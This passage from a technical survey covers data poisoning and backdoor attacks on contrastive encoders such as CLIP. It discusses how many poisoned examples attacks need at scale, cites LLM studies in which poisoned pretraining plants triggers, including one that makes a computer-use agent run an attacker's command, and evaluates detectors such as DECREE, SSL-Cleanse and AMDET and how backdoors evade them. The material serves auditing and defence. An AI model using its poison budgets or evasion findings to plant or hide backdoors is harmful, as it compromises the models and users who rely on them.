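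| One chosen image, image-only | 100,000 images | 1,000 | 1% | 40–100% | 10 |
| One chosen image, image-only | 1.28 million images | about 12,800 | 1% | 70% | 10 |
| Backdoor, image-only | about 130,000 images | 650 | 0.5% | 72–96% | 3 |
| Indiscriminate, image-only | 50,000 images | 50,000 | 100% | accuracy 44.9% instead of 91.8% | – |

These amounts worked, but they are not minimums. Most image-only studies fix the rate at 0.5 or 1 percent and vary other factors. Both Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues varied the rate and found that success rose and then levelled off, so a smaller amount might have done nearly as well.

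### Why the amounts differ

Targeted poisoning of image–text data needs the fewest examples because the encoder only has to memorise one photograph, which may appear nowhere else in the data.

The image–text backdoor took 100 times as many pairs because the encoder has to respond to the trigger in photographs it has never seen, whatever else they show. If only three training photographs carried the trigger, the encoder could memorise those photographs without learning to respond to the trigger.

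Without captions, only some of the training views of a poisoned image teach the link to the target class. If one pair of crops in ten separates the two subjects of a composite image, the composite supplies a useful pair once in ten passes through the data, while a false caption supplies one every pass. That would explain a tenfold difference, but the image-only rate for one chosen image is 10,000 times the image–text rate.

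Much of the remaining gap comes from dataset size. Liu and colleagues planted 500 images, 167 times as many as the three pairs Carlini and Terzis planted, in a training set 60 times smaller. For backdoors, the numbers of poisoned examples are close, with 650 images for Zhang and colleagues and 300 pairs for Carlini and Terzis, but the rates differ by a factor of 50. Comparing only the rates would make image-only encoders seem far harder to backdoor than these experiments suggest.

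Indiscriminate poisoning has to stop the encoder from learning useful features, and every clean image helps the encoder learn them. Its success therefore depends on the share of clean data, which is why the attack by He and colleagues did little extra harm when half of the images were clean.

An attacker with several goals also has to divide the poisoning budget among them. Liu and colleagues attacked three downstream classifiers at once. When they poisoned 1 percent of the data for each classifier, the attacks worked about as well as separate attacks. When the three attacks shared a total of 1 percent, they worked less well.

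How common the target class is in the clean data also matters. When Zhang and colleagues extended their attack to image–text data, its advantage over Carlini and Terzis's backdoor was greatest where the clean data had few pairs about the target class. Many classes are rare in small collections. Yao and colleagues found that, in a set of about a million pairs, more than half of ImageNet's classes had too few captions to supply 30 poisoned texts each. This shortage is only a small obstacle, because an attacker could write new captions.

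### Whether number or rate matters

Suppose a training set grows while the number of poisoned examples stays the same. The attack weakens if the added clean data work against it, and keeps its strength if they do not. Granziol's formula for kernel regression, given earlier, allows for both outcomes. With both similarities set to 1, the poison shifts the score of a triggered input by this fraction of the wrong label's value:

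$$\frac{m}{n\lambda+m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n$ is the size of the training set and $\lambda$ is the penalty on complicated fits. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.001, the shift depends on the poisoning rate $m/n$, so 300 poisoned examples produce 86 percent of the full shift among 50,000 training examples but only 9 percent among 3 million. If $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, $n\lambda$ stays at 50 and the shift depends only on $m$, so it is 86 percent at both sizes. The formula describes supervised regression, so we cannot use it to determine which case applies to CLIP.

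Carlini and Terzis tested the question directly for backdoors. Larger datasets would have cost too much, so they shrank the 3-million-pair Conceptual Captions instead. They also replaced the attack success rate with a steadier measure, the backdoor z-score, which let them train eight models per setting instead of 32:

$$z=\frac{\bar s_{\text{trigger}}-\bar s_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}$$

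The numerator is the average similarity between two images with the trigger minus the average similarity between two ordinary images. The denominator is the standard deviation of the similarities between ordinary images. (The paper's formula divides by the variance, but its reported values fit the standard deviation.) A high score means triggered images cluster together. The score does not measure how many triggered images a classifier assigns to the target class, although that number should rise with the score.

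With 300 poisoned pairs, the score stayed almost the same as the training set grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6 to 0.01 percent. With 75 poisoned pairs, the score stayed high up to a million pairs and dropped at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis suggest that once an attacker has planted enough examples, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

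The same results also fit a minimum poisoning rate. The attack kept its full effect in settings where the rate was at least 0.0075 percent and weakened in the two where it was 0.00375 and 0.0025 percent. If the threshold is a rate between 0.00375 and 0.0075 percent, 300 poisoned pairs would start to fail between 4 and 8 million training pairs, just beyond the largest set tested.

The score's upper limit may also have hidden some weakening. The average similarities given earlier, 0.78 for triggered images and about 0.1 for ordinary ones, are five standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is about 0.14. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so the maximum score is about 6.6. Successful backdoors in the model-size tests scored between 5.1 and 5.9. An attack with more poison than it needs would score near the maximum at every dataset size, even if the clean data were gradually weakening it.

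The threshold also depends on the trigger, so a number measured for one trigger can be wrong for another. Carlini and Terzis compared two versions of one trigger in the full dataset. With 75 poisoned pairs, the first version scored 2.5 and the second almost zero, but with more than 300 pairs the second was much stronger.

The lowest backdoor rate in the paper's text is 0.0005 percent, which would be 15 pairs, but the plotted results start at 150 pairs, or 0.005 percent.

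The evidence that only the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the dataset, is weaker for attacks that target one chosen image. If only the number mattered, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million should have worked at least as often as three among 3 million, but they succeeded 20 percent of the time rather than 40 percent. With 32 models for each attack, that difference is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance.

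The image-only results also leave open whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the training data. At a constant share of 1 percent, Liu and colleagues' attack on a face-mask classifier succeeded in nine of ten trials with 500 poisoned images, ten of ten with 1,000 and seven of ten with about 12,800. The attack still worked on the largest dataset, but the number of poisoned images had grown with it. Separating the two effects would require keeping the number at 500 while adding clean data. Zhang and colleagues found high success on ImageNet subsets of several sizes, but in describing the test they do not say whether they kept the number or the share constant.

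### Model size

Carlini and Terzis found that larger models were easier to backdoor. None of their models with 1 million parameters learned the backdoor. With 5 million parameters, the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. With 30 million, it was between 5.1 and 5.9 every time.

A likely reason is that a small network has little capacity for a rare association alongside everything else it must learn. A small encoder is still not a good defence, because the larger models were also more accurate. The 30-million figure also does not apply to every attack. Liu and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded in eight of ten trials against MobileNet-v2, which has only a few million parameters, though at a poisoning rate of 1 percent.

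Some image encoders in current use are much larger than any in this test, such as the one in CLIP ViT-L/14, which has about 300 million parameters. The trend suggests that such a model would be at least as easy to backdoor. However, the score was already near its ceiling at 30 million parameters, so the test cannot show whether a larger model would need fewer poisoned examples.

### Extrapolating to 400 million pairs

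For a training set the size of CLIP's, the choice between a constant number and a constant rate makes an enormous difference:

| Attack | Largest clean set behind the figure | Needed among 400 million if the number is constant | Needed if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen image, image–text | 3 million pairs | 3 | 400 |
| Backdoor, image–text | 3 million pairs | 300 | 40,000 |
| Backdoor, image-only | about 130,000 images | 650 | 2 million |

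A minimum rate for image–text backdoors, as described above, would put the requirement between 15,000 and 30,000 pairs.

One contrastive experiment has reached this scale. In the test described earlier, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, and their success shows that targeted poisoning can work in a dataset of this size. But 1,000 is more than the 400 pairs that a constant rate would require, so the result favours neither assumption.

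The corresponding estimates for backdoors are large extrapolations. The image–text estimate scales up a test on 3 million pairs by a factor of 133, and the image-only estimate scales up a test on 130,000 images by a factor of about 3,000. Liu and colleagues' run on the full ImageNet used ten times as many images as the image-only test, but it covered only targeted poisoning.

More recent work on CLIP has often used datasets no larger than these. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports experiments on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that were still online, and Yao and colleagues reported their main targeted result on one million pairs. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) fine-tuned existing CLIP models on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3 percent) were poisoned. A poisoning rate from fine-tuning does not apply to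 pre-training because it excludes the clean data the model learned from earlier.

Larger tests are difficult because they require so much compute. At the GPU time per pair in Carlini and Terzis's experiments, training one model on 400 million pairs would take about 13,000 GPU-hours, and training 32 would take more than 400,000. Newer hardware is faster, but few research groups could use that much compute for one point in a graph.

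*Detecting Backdoor Samples* found unintentional backdoors in web-crawled datasets that developers had already used to train popular open-source models. This is some evidence from outside the laboratory that ordinary clean data do not always remove a backdoor. But because these backdoors did not come from controlled tests, we cannot use them to determine how many examples were necessary.

The difference between needing 300 poisoned images and needing 40,000 hardly matters to an attacker who can buy expired domains. The domains that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60 a year covered about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, which would have been enough even at a constant poisoning rate. The difference matters more to an attacker who has to post each image by hand.

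### Evidence from language models

Researchers have run much larger tests on generative language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

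The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more complicated behaviour, making a model that operates a computer run an attacker's command when it encounters a trigger. They pre-trained each model on poisoned data, then trained it further on clean data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13.1 percent of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 percent for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent for one with 4 billion.

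This supports Carlini and Terzis's finding that larger models are easier to backdoor. It does not separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of the poisoning rate, because all the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the largest model, using a different trigger that worked less well. Attack success was 20.0 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, 0.8 percent at 0.01 percent, and 1.4 percent at 0.0005 percent. Each figure comes from one training run, which may be why success was slightly higher at the lowest rate than at the middle one.

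The lowest rate still amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models output gibberish. So even among language models, the number needed depends on the behaviour, the trigger, the later training and how the attacker writes the poison. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of document at the same rate, and the attack succeeded 92.7 percent of the time with one and 3.2 percent with the other.

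*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When only 20 percent of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the model gave misaligned answers 16 percent of the time when the trigger was present. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples, which lacked the trigger, taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with the trigger instead of with the task in general. If contrastive encoders behave the same way, the number and rate of poisoned examples would not be enough to predict an attack's effect, because the content of the clean data would matter too.

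These results don't settle how many poisoned examples are enough in contrastive learning, because there is no obvious way to convert the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues into a number of image–caption pairs. Each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, and the model had to predict every token. An image–caption pair provides two matches in each pass through the data, one from image to caption and one from caption to image.

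The losses also differ in that a language model's loss on one document does not depend on the rest of the batch, whereas InfoNCE compares each pair with all the others. If 1,000 classes were equally common, a batch of 1,024 pairs, as in Carlini and Terzis's experiments, would contain about one genuine example of the target class. CLIP's batch of 32,768 would contain about 33, and training would push a poisoned image away from the captions of all these examples. Developers who train on more data may also use larger batches, so the effect of dataset size could depend on batch size, which the language-model tests do not address.

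The number of poisoned pairs per batch could also have affected Carlini and Terzis's own test. Souly and colleagues found that when they put more poison in each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. With 300 poisoned pairs and batches of 1,024, a training set of 50,000 puts about six poisoned pairs in each batch, while a set of 3 million puts about one in every ten batches. If having more poisoned pairs per batch weakened the attack in the small sets, and clean data weakened it in the large ones, the two effects could have cancelled out to produce the flat result.

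### Stating an estimate

An estimate should give the attacker's goal, the type of data, the number and rate of poisoned examples, the size of the model and the uncertainty. The table lists these for an image–text backdoor, first as Carlini and Terzis tested it and then for a training set the size of CLIP's.

| | Tested | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Backdoor with about 50% success against a zero-shot classifier | The same |
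| Data | 3 million image–caption pairs, 30 epochs | 400 million image–caption pairs |
| Number | 300 | 300 to 40,000 |
| Rate | 0.01% | 0.000075% to 0.01% |
| Model size | About 30 million parameters | About 300 million parameters |
| Uncertainty | 32 models, one dataset, one kind of trigger | Scaling tests stop at 3 million pairs and 30 million parameters; another trigger could fall outside the range |

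An auditor deciding how thoroughly to inspect the data should plan for the low end of the range. If an attacker plants 40,000 pairs and a filter removes 99 percent of them, 400 remain. Those 400 would be harmless if the attack needs a fixed fraction of the dataset, but more than enough if it needs a fixed number of pairs.

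## Testing whether a trained encoder has been poisoned

Filtering can miss poisoned examples, and someone who downloads a trained encoder may not have its training data. In either case, the next step is to test the encoder itself. Testing is much easier when the auditor suspects a particular trigger, such as a mark that recurred in mismatched image–caption pairs.

### Testing a suspected trigger

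A successful backdoor makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for unrelated photographs that carry the trigger. To check for this, an auditor adds the suspected trigger to a few hundred varied photographs and measures how much the average similarity between their embeddings rises. The backdoor z-score from the previous section expresses that rise in standard deviations. The CLIP model that Carlini and Terzis poisoned scored about 5.

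Their printed formula, which divides by the variance, would give about 37 for the same model. The difference matters when comparing a score with published ones. For example, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, counted some of their encoders as backdoored only if the score was above 2.5. For the CLIP model to reach 2.5, triggered images would need an average similarity of 0.44 with the standard deviation, but only 0.15 with the variance.

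A z-score of 5 does not have the meaning that "five sigma" has in a significance test. The standard deviation describes how much individual pairs of images differ, not how uncertain the average is. With hundreds of photographs the average is very precise, so even a harmless shift would be statistically significant. Harmless shifts do occur, because a trigger puts the same pixels into every picture. Feng and colleagues measured the average similarity of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images in a clean and a backdoored encoder:

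| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The auditor should therefore run the same test on a clean encoder and try a few arbitrary marks of the same size on the suspect one.

The z-score does not reveal where the triggered images have gone. For that, Sun and colleagues compare class averages. Let $c_k$ be the mean embedding of class $k$ out of $K$ classes, and $c_{\text{trig}}$ the mean embedding of the triggered images. The normalised centroid similarity is

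$$S=\frac{\cos(c_{\text{trig}},c_{\text{target}})}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(c_{\text{trig}},c_k)}$$

If the triggered images have a similarity of 0.6 with trucks and 0.1 with each of nine other classes, the denominator is 0.15 and $S$ is 4. An $S$ of 1 would mean the triggered images are no closer to trucks than to the average class. The ratio becomes unreliable when the denominator is near zero. If the nine other similarities were each −0.05, $S$ would rise to 40, although the triggered images would be no closer to trucks than before. Reporting the individual similarities as well is safer.

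Averages also hide how scattered the images are. Suppose each triggered image has a similarity of 0.3 with the truck direction, and the rest of its embedding points in a different direction for each image. Averaging cancels these differences, so the centroid points almost exactly towards trucks. But two triggered images have a similarity of only $0.3^2=0.09$, which gives a z-score of about zero in the CLIP example, where ordinary images average 0.1. Triggered images can also form a tight cluster that is not close to any class. An auditor therefore needs to measure both the centroid's similarity to each class and the similarity between triggered images, along with the attack success rate for each classifier in use.

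The entanglement ratio looks at individual neighbours instead of averages. Li and colleagues introduced it to compare backdoors in supervised and contrastive models. They build a pool with equal numbers of images from every class and the same number of poisoned images, then take $m$ other genuine images of the target class and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each in the pool. For any group $c$, which can be a class or the poison,

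$$\mathrm{ER}(c)=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{x}\big|\{x'\in\mathcal N_k(x):\ x'\text{ belongs to group }c\}\big|$$

where $\mathcal N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours of $x$. A high ratio for the poison means that genuine target-class images have many poisoned neighbours.

### How contrastive poison differs from supervised poison

The entanglement ratio quantifies the contrast described earlier, in which poisoned images stay separate from the target class in supervised models but mix with it in contrastive models. In supervised models, the poison's ratio was about the same as that of an unrelated class, even though the poisoned images had the target label. In contrastive models, the poison's ratio was much higher than that of any class except the target. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, it was about 31 percent, as high as the target class's ratio. If neighbours were random, each of the 101 groups would get about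 1 percent. The same contrast appeared with a patch trigger and with three other network designs.

The 31 percent figure is hard to interpret because the poisoned images in these contrastive attacks are photographs of the target class with a trigger added. An encoder that ignored the trigger would also place them among the genuine images and give the two groups equal ratios. This encoder did not ignore the trigger, because the attack succeeded 88.8 percent of the time. An auditor who doesn't know the success rate should add the suspected trigger to photographs from other classes, which a clean encoder would keep away from the target class. The sample sizes are also unclear. The paper reports 800 images per group and 1,000 test images, but CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, so the CIFAR-100 figure must come from a different sample.

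Supervised and contrastive models also differ in how quickly they learn poison. In a supervised model, a trigger is usually a simpler clue to the label than the photograph's content, so the loss on poisoned examples drops within the first few epochs. In the contrastive runs, that loss fell at about the same pace as the loss on clean examples. Without labels, the encoder has to learn the trigger together with the content of the class.

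This also explains why attack success rises and then falls as the trigger gets stronger. Li and colleagues estimated how much information about the original photograph remained in the embedding of its poisoned version, and found that it fell steadily as trigger strength increased. A faint trigger does little to connect the poisoned images with one another, while a very strong one connects them but hides the class content that would have connected them with the target class. A supervised attack does not need that content because the label connects the poisoned images with the target class.

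Patches showed a similar rise and fall. With SimCLR, enlarging the patch raised the success rate from chance to 57 percent, but enlarging it further reduced the rate to almost zero. A trigger that is too strong to work could still bunch images together, so a high z-score does not by itself prove an attack would succeed.

Earlier layers of the network do not separate the trigger from the class content either. Li and colleagues cut off a poisoned encoder at four successive depths and fitted a classifier at each. As depth increased, clean accuracy rose from 64.5 to 83.1 percent and attack success rose from 15.2 to 86.4 percent.

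### Why older detectors fail

Detectors built for supervised models rely on the differences that contrastive training removes. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Li and colleagues, the results were:

| Detector and measure | Supervised backdoor | Contrastive backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-based isolation: poison found among the 1% of examples it isolates | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| SCAn: poison found at a false positive rate of 0.5% | 63% | 28% |
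| Neural Cleanse, faint texture as trigger: anomaly index | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Neural Cleanse, patch as trigger: anomaly index | 4.57 | 1.09 |

Loss-based isolation, from Anti-Backdoor Learning, sets aside the examples whose loss falls fastest. On contrastive data it did little better than the 1 percent expected by chance. But when it isolated 5 percent of the data, it found 39.6 percent of the poison, about eight times as much as random selection would. Li and colleagues attribute this increase to the low poisoning rate, but that cannot explain why the method beat random selection.

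Allowing more false alarms did not help SCAn, which detects unusual groups within a class, find the texture trigger. Its detection rate was still only 28 percent at a false positive rate of 2 percent. With a patch trigger, its detection rate in the contrastive encoder rose from 28.4 to 76.7 percent over the same range of false positive rates. The failure therefore depends on the trigger as well as the training method.

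Neural Cleanse tests a classifier instead of the training data. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign images from all other classes to that class. It reports a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small patch (an anomaly index above 2). The comparison between supervised and contrastive training is clear only for the patch trigger, because Neural Cleanse missed the supervised backdoor too when the trigger was a texture. This is unsurprising, since the method searches for small triggers.

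STRIP examines inputs while a model is in use. It overlays other pictures on each input and flags the input as triggered if the prediction hardly changes. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it caught 1.1 percent of the triggered inputs, no better than chance. Li and colleagues suspect that the overlay affects triggered and genuine images alike because their embeddings are so similar.

Testing a classifier built on the encoder has a further weakness, because the classifier may not include the attacker's target class. Feng and colleagues built three classifiers on one backdoored encoder. Neural Cleanse gave an index of 2.18 for the classifier that included the target, but only 1.23 and 1.49 for the two that did not. The test can also fail when the target class is present. In *SSL-Cleanse*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) poisoned CIFAR-10 data with a patch, using "airplane" as the target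 class. The index was 2.05 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, barely over the threshold, and 1.42 for an STL10 classifier, although STL10 also includes that class. With the CTRL attack, Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor even in the CIFAR-10 classifier.

One trace of the backdoor survives in contrastive encoders, where triggered images cluster unusually tightly. Li and colleagues measured the average distance between images within each group in a SimCLR encoder, then rescaled the distances so that the smallest was 0. Triggered images scored 0, and every clean class scored at least 0.56. Triggered images can therefore mix with the target class and still form a tight cluster inside its wider region. Methods that search for unknown triggers can use this cluster because finding it requires neither labels nor a classifier.

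### Searching for an unknown patch

DECREE, the method that Feng and colleagues developed, searches for the smallest patch that makes all images look nearly the same to the encoder. Let $a$ be a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each pixel the patch replaces, and let $t$ be the patch's content. An image $x$ with the patch becomes

$$x'=(1-a)\odot x+a\odot t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search adjusts $a$ and $t$ to minimise the total size of $a$ while keeping the average cosine similarity between patched images above 0.99.

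A large enough patch makes any encoder produce similar representations for all images, since covering the whole picture makes the images identical. A much smaller patch is enough on a backdoored encoder because training has already taught it to map images with the trigger to similar representations. DECREE measures the patch as a share of the whole image and reports a backdoor if that share is below 0.1. The patch it recovers doesn't have to match the real trigger.

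The search needs access to the encoder and a set of ordinary images, which can come from a different dataset. Feng and colleagues normally used 1,000 images, but using 50 hardly changed the result. One search took 15 to 20 seconds on a small encoder.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It found 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. These error rates are much too optimistic for encoders poisoned through data planted on the web. For 297 of the backdoored encoders, the researchers used BadEncoder, which alters the encoder directly, and they kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. The other 36 were CLIP encoders poisoned with false image–caption pairs, and DECREE found 33 of them. All 36 had passed the z-score cut-off of 2.5, so the test included no weak backdoors.

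DECREE did worse on image-only poisoning. It detected CorruptEncoder, with a patch size of about 0.08, but missed both CTRL and the early patch attack by Saha and colleagues, with sizes of about 0.23. CTRL's trigger covers the whole image, so searching for a small patch is unsuited to detecting it. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure on Saha's attack to that attack's low success rate. Zheng and colleagues report that DECREE's accuracy on these two attacks is about 50 percent, the same as guessing when half the encoders are poisoned.

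An attacker who controls training can also make a backdoor harder to detect, but the attack then succeeds less often. When Feng and colleagues trained encoders to keep triggered images apart, the patch DECREE recovered grew from 0.056 to 0.14 of the image, which is above the detection threshold and therefore not flagged. The average attack success rate fell from 99.7 to 69.9 percent. They take this as evidence that DECREE is difficult to evade, but a backdoor that works on 70 percent of images is still dangerous.

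### Searching one cluster at a time

SSL-Cleanse, the method of Zheng and colleagues, adapts Neural Cleanse to encoders by replacing classes with clusters. It embeds a set of unlabelled images, estimates how many clusters they form and groups them. For each cluster, it then searches for changes that would make images from other clusters resemble those in that cluster. It searches separately for a small patch and for a faint change that may cover the whole image, and the second search aims to catch triggers like CTRL's.

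To decide whether one cluster is unusually easy to imitate, the method compares the size $s_i$ of its trigger with the sizes for all clusters:

$$M_i=\frac{|s_i-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{median}\big(|s-\mathrm{median}(s)|\big)}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose the median size is 100 and the typical deviation from it is 15. A cluster that needs a trigger of size 50 has an index of $(100-50)/22.2=2.25$, so the method reports a backdoor.

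A fixed threshold of 2 becomes harder to justify as the number of clusters grows. If trigger sizes were independent and normally distributed, a clean encoder would have about a 21 percent chance of at least one suspiciously small trigger among 10 clusters, and a 90 percent chance among 100. The false alarm rate on ImageNet-100 was about 15 percent, so the sizes do not fit those assumptions. Still, an auditor should set the threshold using clean encoders of the same kind instead of using the published one.

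Zheng and colleagues tested 600 clean encoders and 600 that they had poisoned through the training data, using CTRL and the attack by Saha and colleagues. The method correctly classified 976 of the 1,200 (81.3 percent). Adding up the results for each attack and dataset shows that it found 75 percent of the poisoned encoders and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the clean ones. These results look worse than DECREE's, but the test was much closer to what an auditor faces, because the attacks changed only the training data, not the training process, and the average attack success rate in each group of poisoned encoders was between 32 and 82 percent.

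The method needs more data than DECREE. The main tests used a set of images 10 percent the size of the training set, and halving the number of images reduced accuracy from 80 to 71 percent in one CIFAR-10 test. One search on ImageNet-100 took about 20 minutes. The method also depends on a good estimate of the number of clusters. A standard procedure found only 20 clusters in ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, and Zheng and colleagues had to modify it to get the right number. Web images have no fixed list of classes to check such an estimate against.

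SSL-Cleanse, Neural Cleanse and DECREE can all miss an effective backdoor. Sun and colleagues ran them on encoders they had poisoned with BLTO, an attack whose trigger varies from image to image. SSL-Cleanse gave an index of 1.56 and Neural Cleanse gave 1.34, both below the detection threshold of 2, and DECREE also found nothing. Without any defence, the attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues had an interest in showing that their attack evades detection, and they had to reimplement SSL-Cleanse themselves. But their result is plausible, because all three methods search for one fixed pattern that works on every image.

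### Testing the text encoder

The methods above apply only to image encoders. In a CLIP-style model, a phrase can also act as a trigger. Such triggers are hard to search for because text consists of discrete tokens instead of continuous pixel values. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (December 2025) avoid that search by looking for a vector instead of a phrase. A text encoder computes a vector for every token. They found that in backdoored encoders, the vectors of all the tokens in a triggered text became very similar, with an average similarity of about 0.8. The cause appears to be attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from others. Most attention in an ordinary text goes to a marker at the beginning, but in a triggered text it shifts to the trigger, which then outweighs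 the other words.

The AMDET method inserts a vector into a few thousand ordinary texts and adjusts that vector until the tokens become alike and the encoder's output moves away from both its original output and that of a trusted "anchor" model. In practice, the anchor is the official CLIP model or an earlier version of the encoder under test.

Clean encoders can react in the same way as poisoned ones. Wang and colleagues found a vector that causes this reaction in OpenAI's official CLIP. With the vector in its text input, an image generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the text described. They call this a natural backdoor feature. To reduce false alarms, AMDET also checks how the loss changes around the vector it finds. The loss forms a smooth bowl in backdoored encoders and a more irregular shape in clean ones.

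Wang and colleagues tested 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 clean ones that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning. Overall, 91.9 percent of the models that AMDET flagged were backdoored, and it found 88.9 percent of all backdoored models. Assuming equal numbers of clean and backdoored models of each type, the error rates were roughly:

| Text encoder | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
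|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | 96% | 13% |
| SigLIP | 79% | 0% |

The false alarm rate may be higher. In further tests with what appear to be the same settings, only 75.7 percent of the models AMDET flagged were backdoored. With equal numbers of backdoored and clean models, that means AMDET flagged about 31 percent of the clean ones.

AMDET depends on comparing a model with the anchor, and it found no backdoored models when Wang and colleagues removed that comparison. If poisoned web data had affected the original pre-training, the anchor could contain the same backdoor, and AMDET could miss it. The method is therefore suited to checking somebody else's fine-tuned version of a trusted model, not the trusted model itself. All the backdoors in the main tests came from fine-tuning with an altered loss, so the detection rates for backdoors created by planting text data are unknown.

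### An order of tests

The cheap and specific tests should come first:

1. Find or train a clean encoder with the same design, ideally more than one. Every measure needs a baseline, and natural variation between clean encoders sets the false alarm rate.
2. Add each suspected trigger to photographs from many classes, at several strengths. Compare the z-score, the centroid similarities and the attack success rate with those of the clean encoder.
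3. Run DECREE to search for an unknown patch. It takes so little time that an auditor can repeat it with different images and starting points.
4. Run SSL-Cleanse if there are enough images and the number of clusters is reasonably clear. This extends the search to weaker backdoors and to faint triggers that cover the whole picture.
5. For an image–text model, test the text encoder with AMDET if a trustworthy anchor exists.
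6. Try any recovered trigger on new photographs and on the classifiers that people will use. If it sends most of them to one class, and does not do so with a clean encoder, the auditor has found a real weakness even if nobody planted it.

An encoder needs to be tested again after fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) concerns backdoors that become active only when the encoder is fine-tuned, so a clean result applies only to the version tested.

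How much a negative result should reassure depends on the test's error rates and on how likely poisoning was to begin with. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an encoder contains a backdoor like those in the SSL-Cleanse experiments. With a detection rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 12.3 percent, the chance after a negative result is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.25}{0.10\times0.25+0.90\times0.877}\approx 3\%$$

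A positive result would raise the probability that the encoder is poisoned to about 40 percent, which is enough to justify further tests but not to conclude that it is poisoned. The calculation covers only backdoors similar to those in the experiments. If this test and DECREE both find nothing, the auditor cannot multiply their miss rates, because the methods share assumptions and can miss the same backdoor.

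A negative DECREE test means only that the search found no fixed patch, covering less than a tenth of the image, that makes the encoder's embeddings nearly identical. It does not show that the encoder is free of poisoning, because the test does not cover triggers that vary with the image, weak backdoors or general damage to accuracy.

Searching for a trigger does not detect targeted poisoning, because that attack has no trigger and may change the representation of only one photograph. The auditor can check photographs that an attacker might choose, such as a company's logo or a politician's portrait, by comparing their nearest neighbours and predicted classes with those from a trusted encoder. None of these tests can identify the affected photograph if the auditor doesn't already have it.

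## Removing poisoned data and repairing an encoder

A defender can remove poisoned examples before training, change how the encoder learns from them, alter the encoder's weights afterwards, or screen its inputs once it is deployed. Nearly every method lowers accuracy, requires clean data or adds computing time. The choice depends mostly on whether the defender has the training data, only the weights, or neither.

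### Filtering the data and retraining

A poisoned example removed before training cannot shift any embedding. However, many filters need an encoder trained on the suspect data to find such examples. The defender then has to train twice and loses the clean examples that the filter removes by mistake.

PatchSearch, which Tejankar and colleagues built for image-only data, groups the training images by their embeddings. It then cuts a suspicious patch from one image and pastes it onto others. If many of those images move to the same group, the patch is probably a trigger, and the method removes the images that contain it. This works only if the encoder that produced the embeddings has learned the backdoor and the trigger is a compact patch.

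*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on data in which 1 percent of the images were poisoned. PatchSearch alone found 23.1 percent of the images poisoned by Saha and colleagues' patch attack. Adding a classifier trained to recognise poisoned images with the help of 10,000 clean ones raised this to 98.3 percent. Most of the benefit therefore depends on having 10,000 images that someone has verified as clean.

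For image–text data, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* uses the density of the embedding space. A backdoor gathers the few images that carry the trigger in a region with few other images. Let $r_k(x)$ be the distance from an image's embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in a random sample of the data, and let $\mathcal N_k(x)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours. A simple detector of this kind computes

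$$\rho(x)=\frac{r_k(x)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal N_k(x)} r_k(x')}$$

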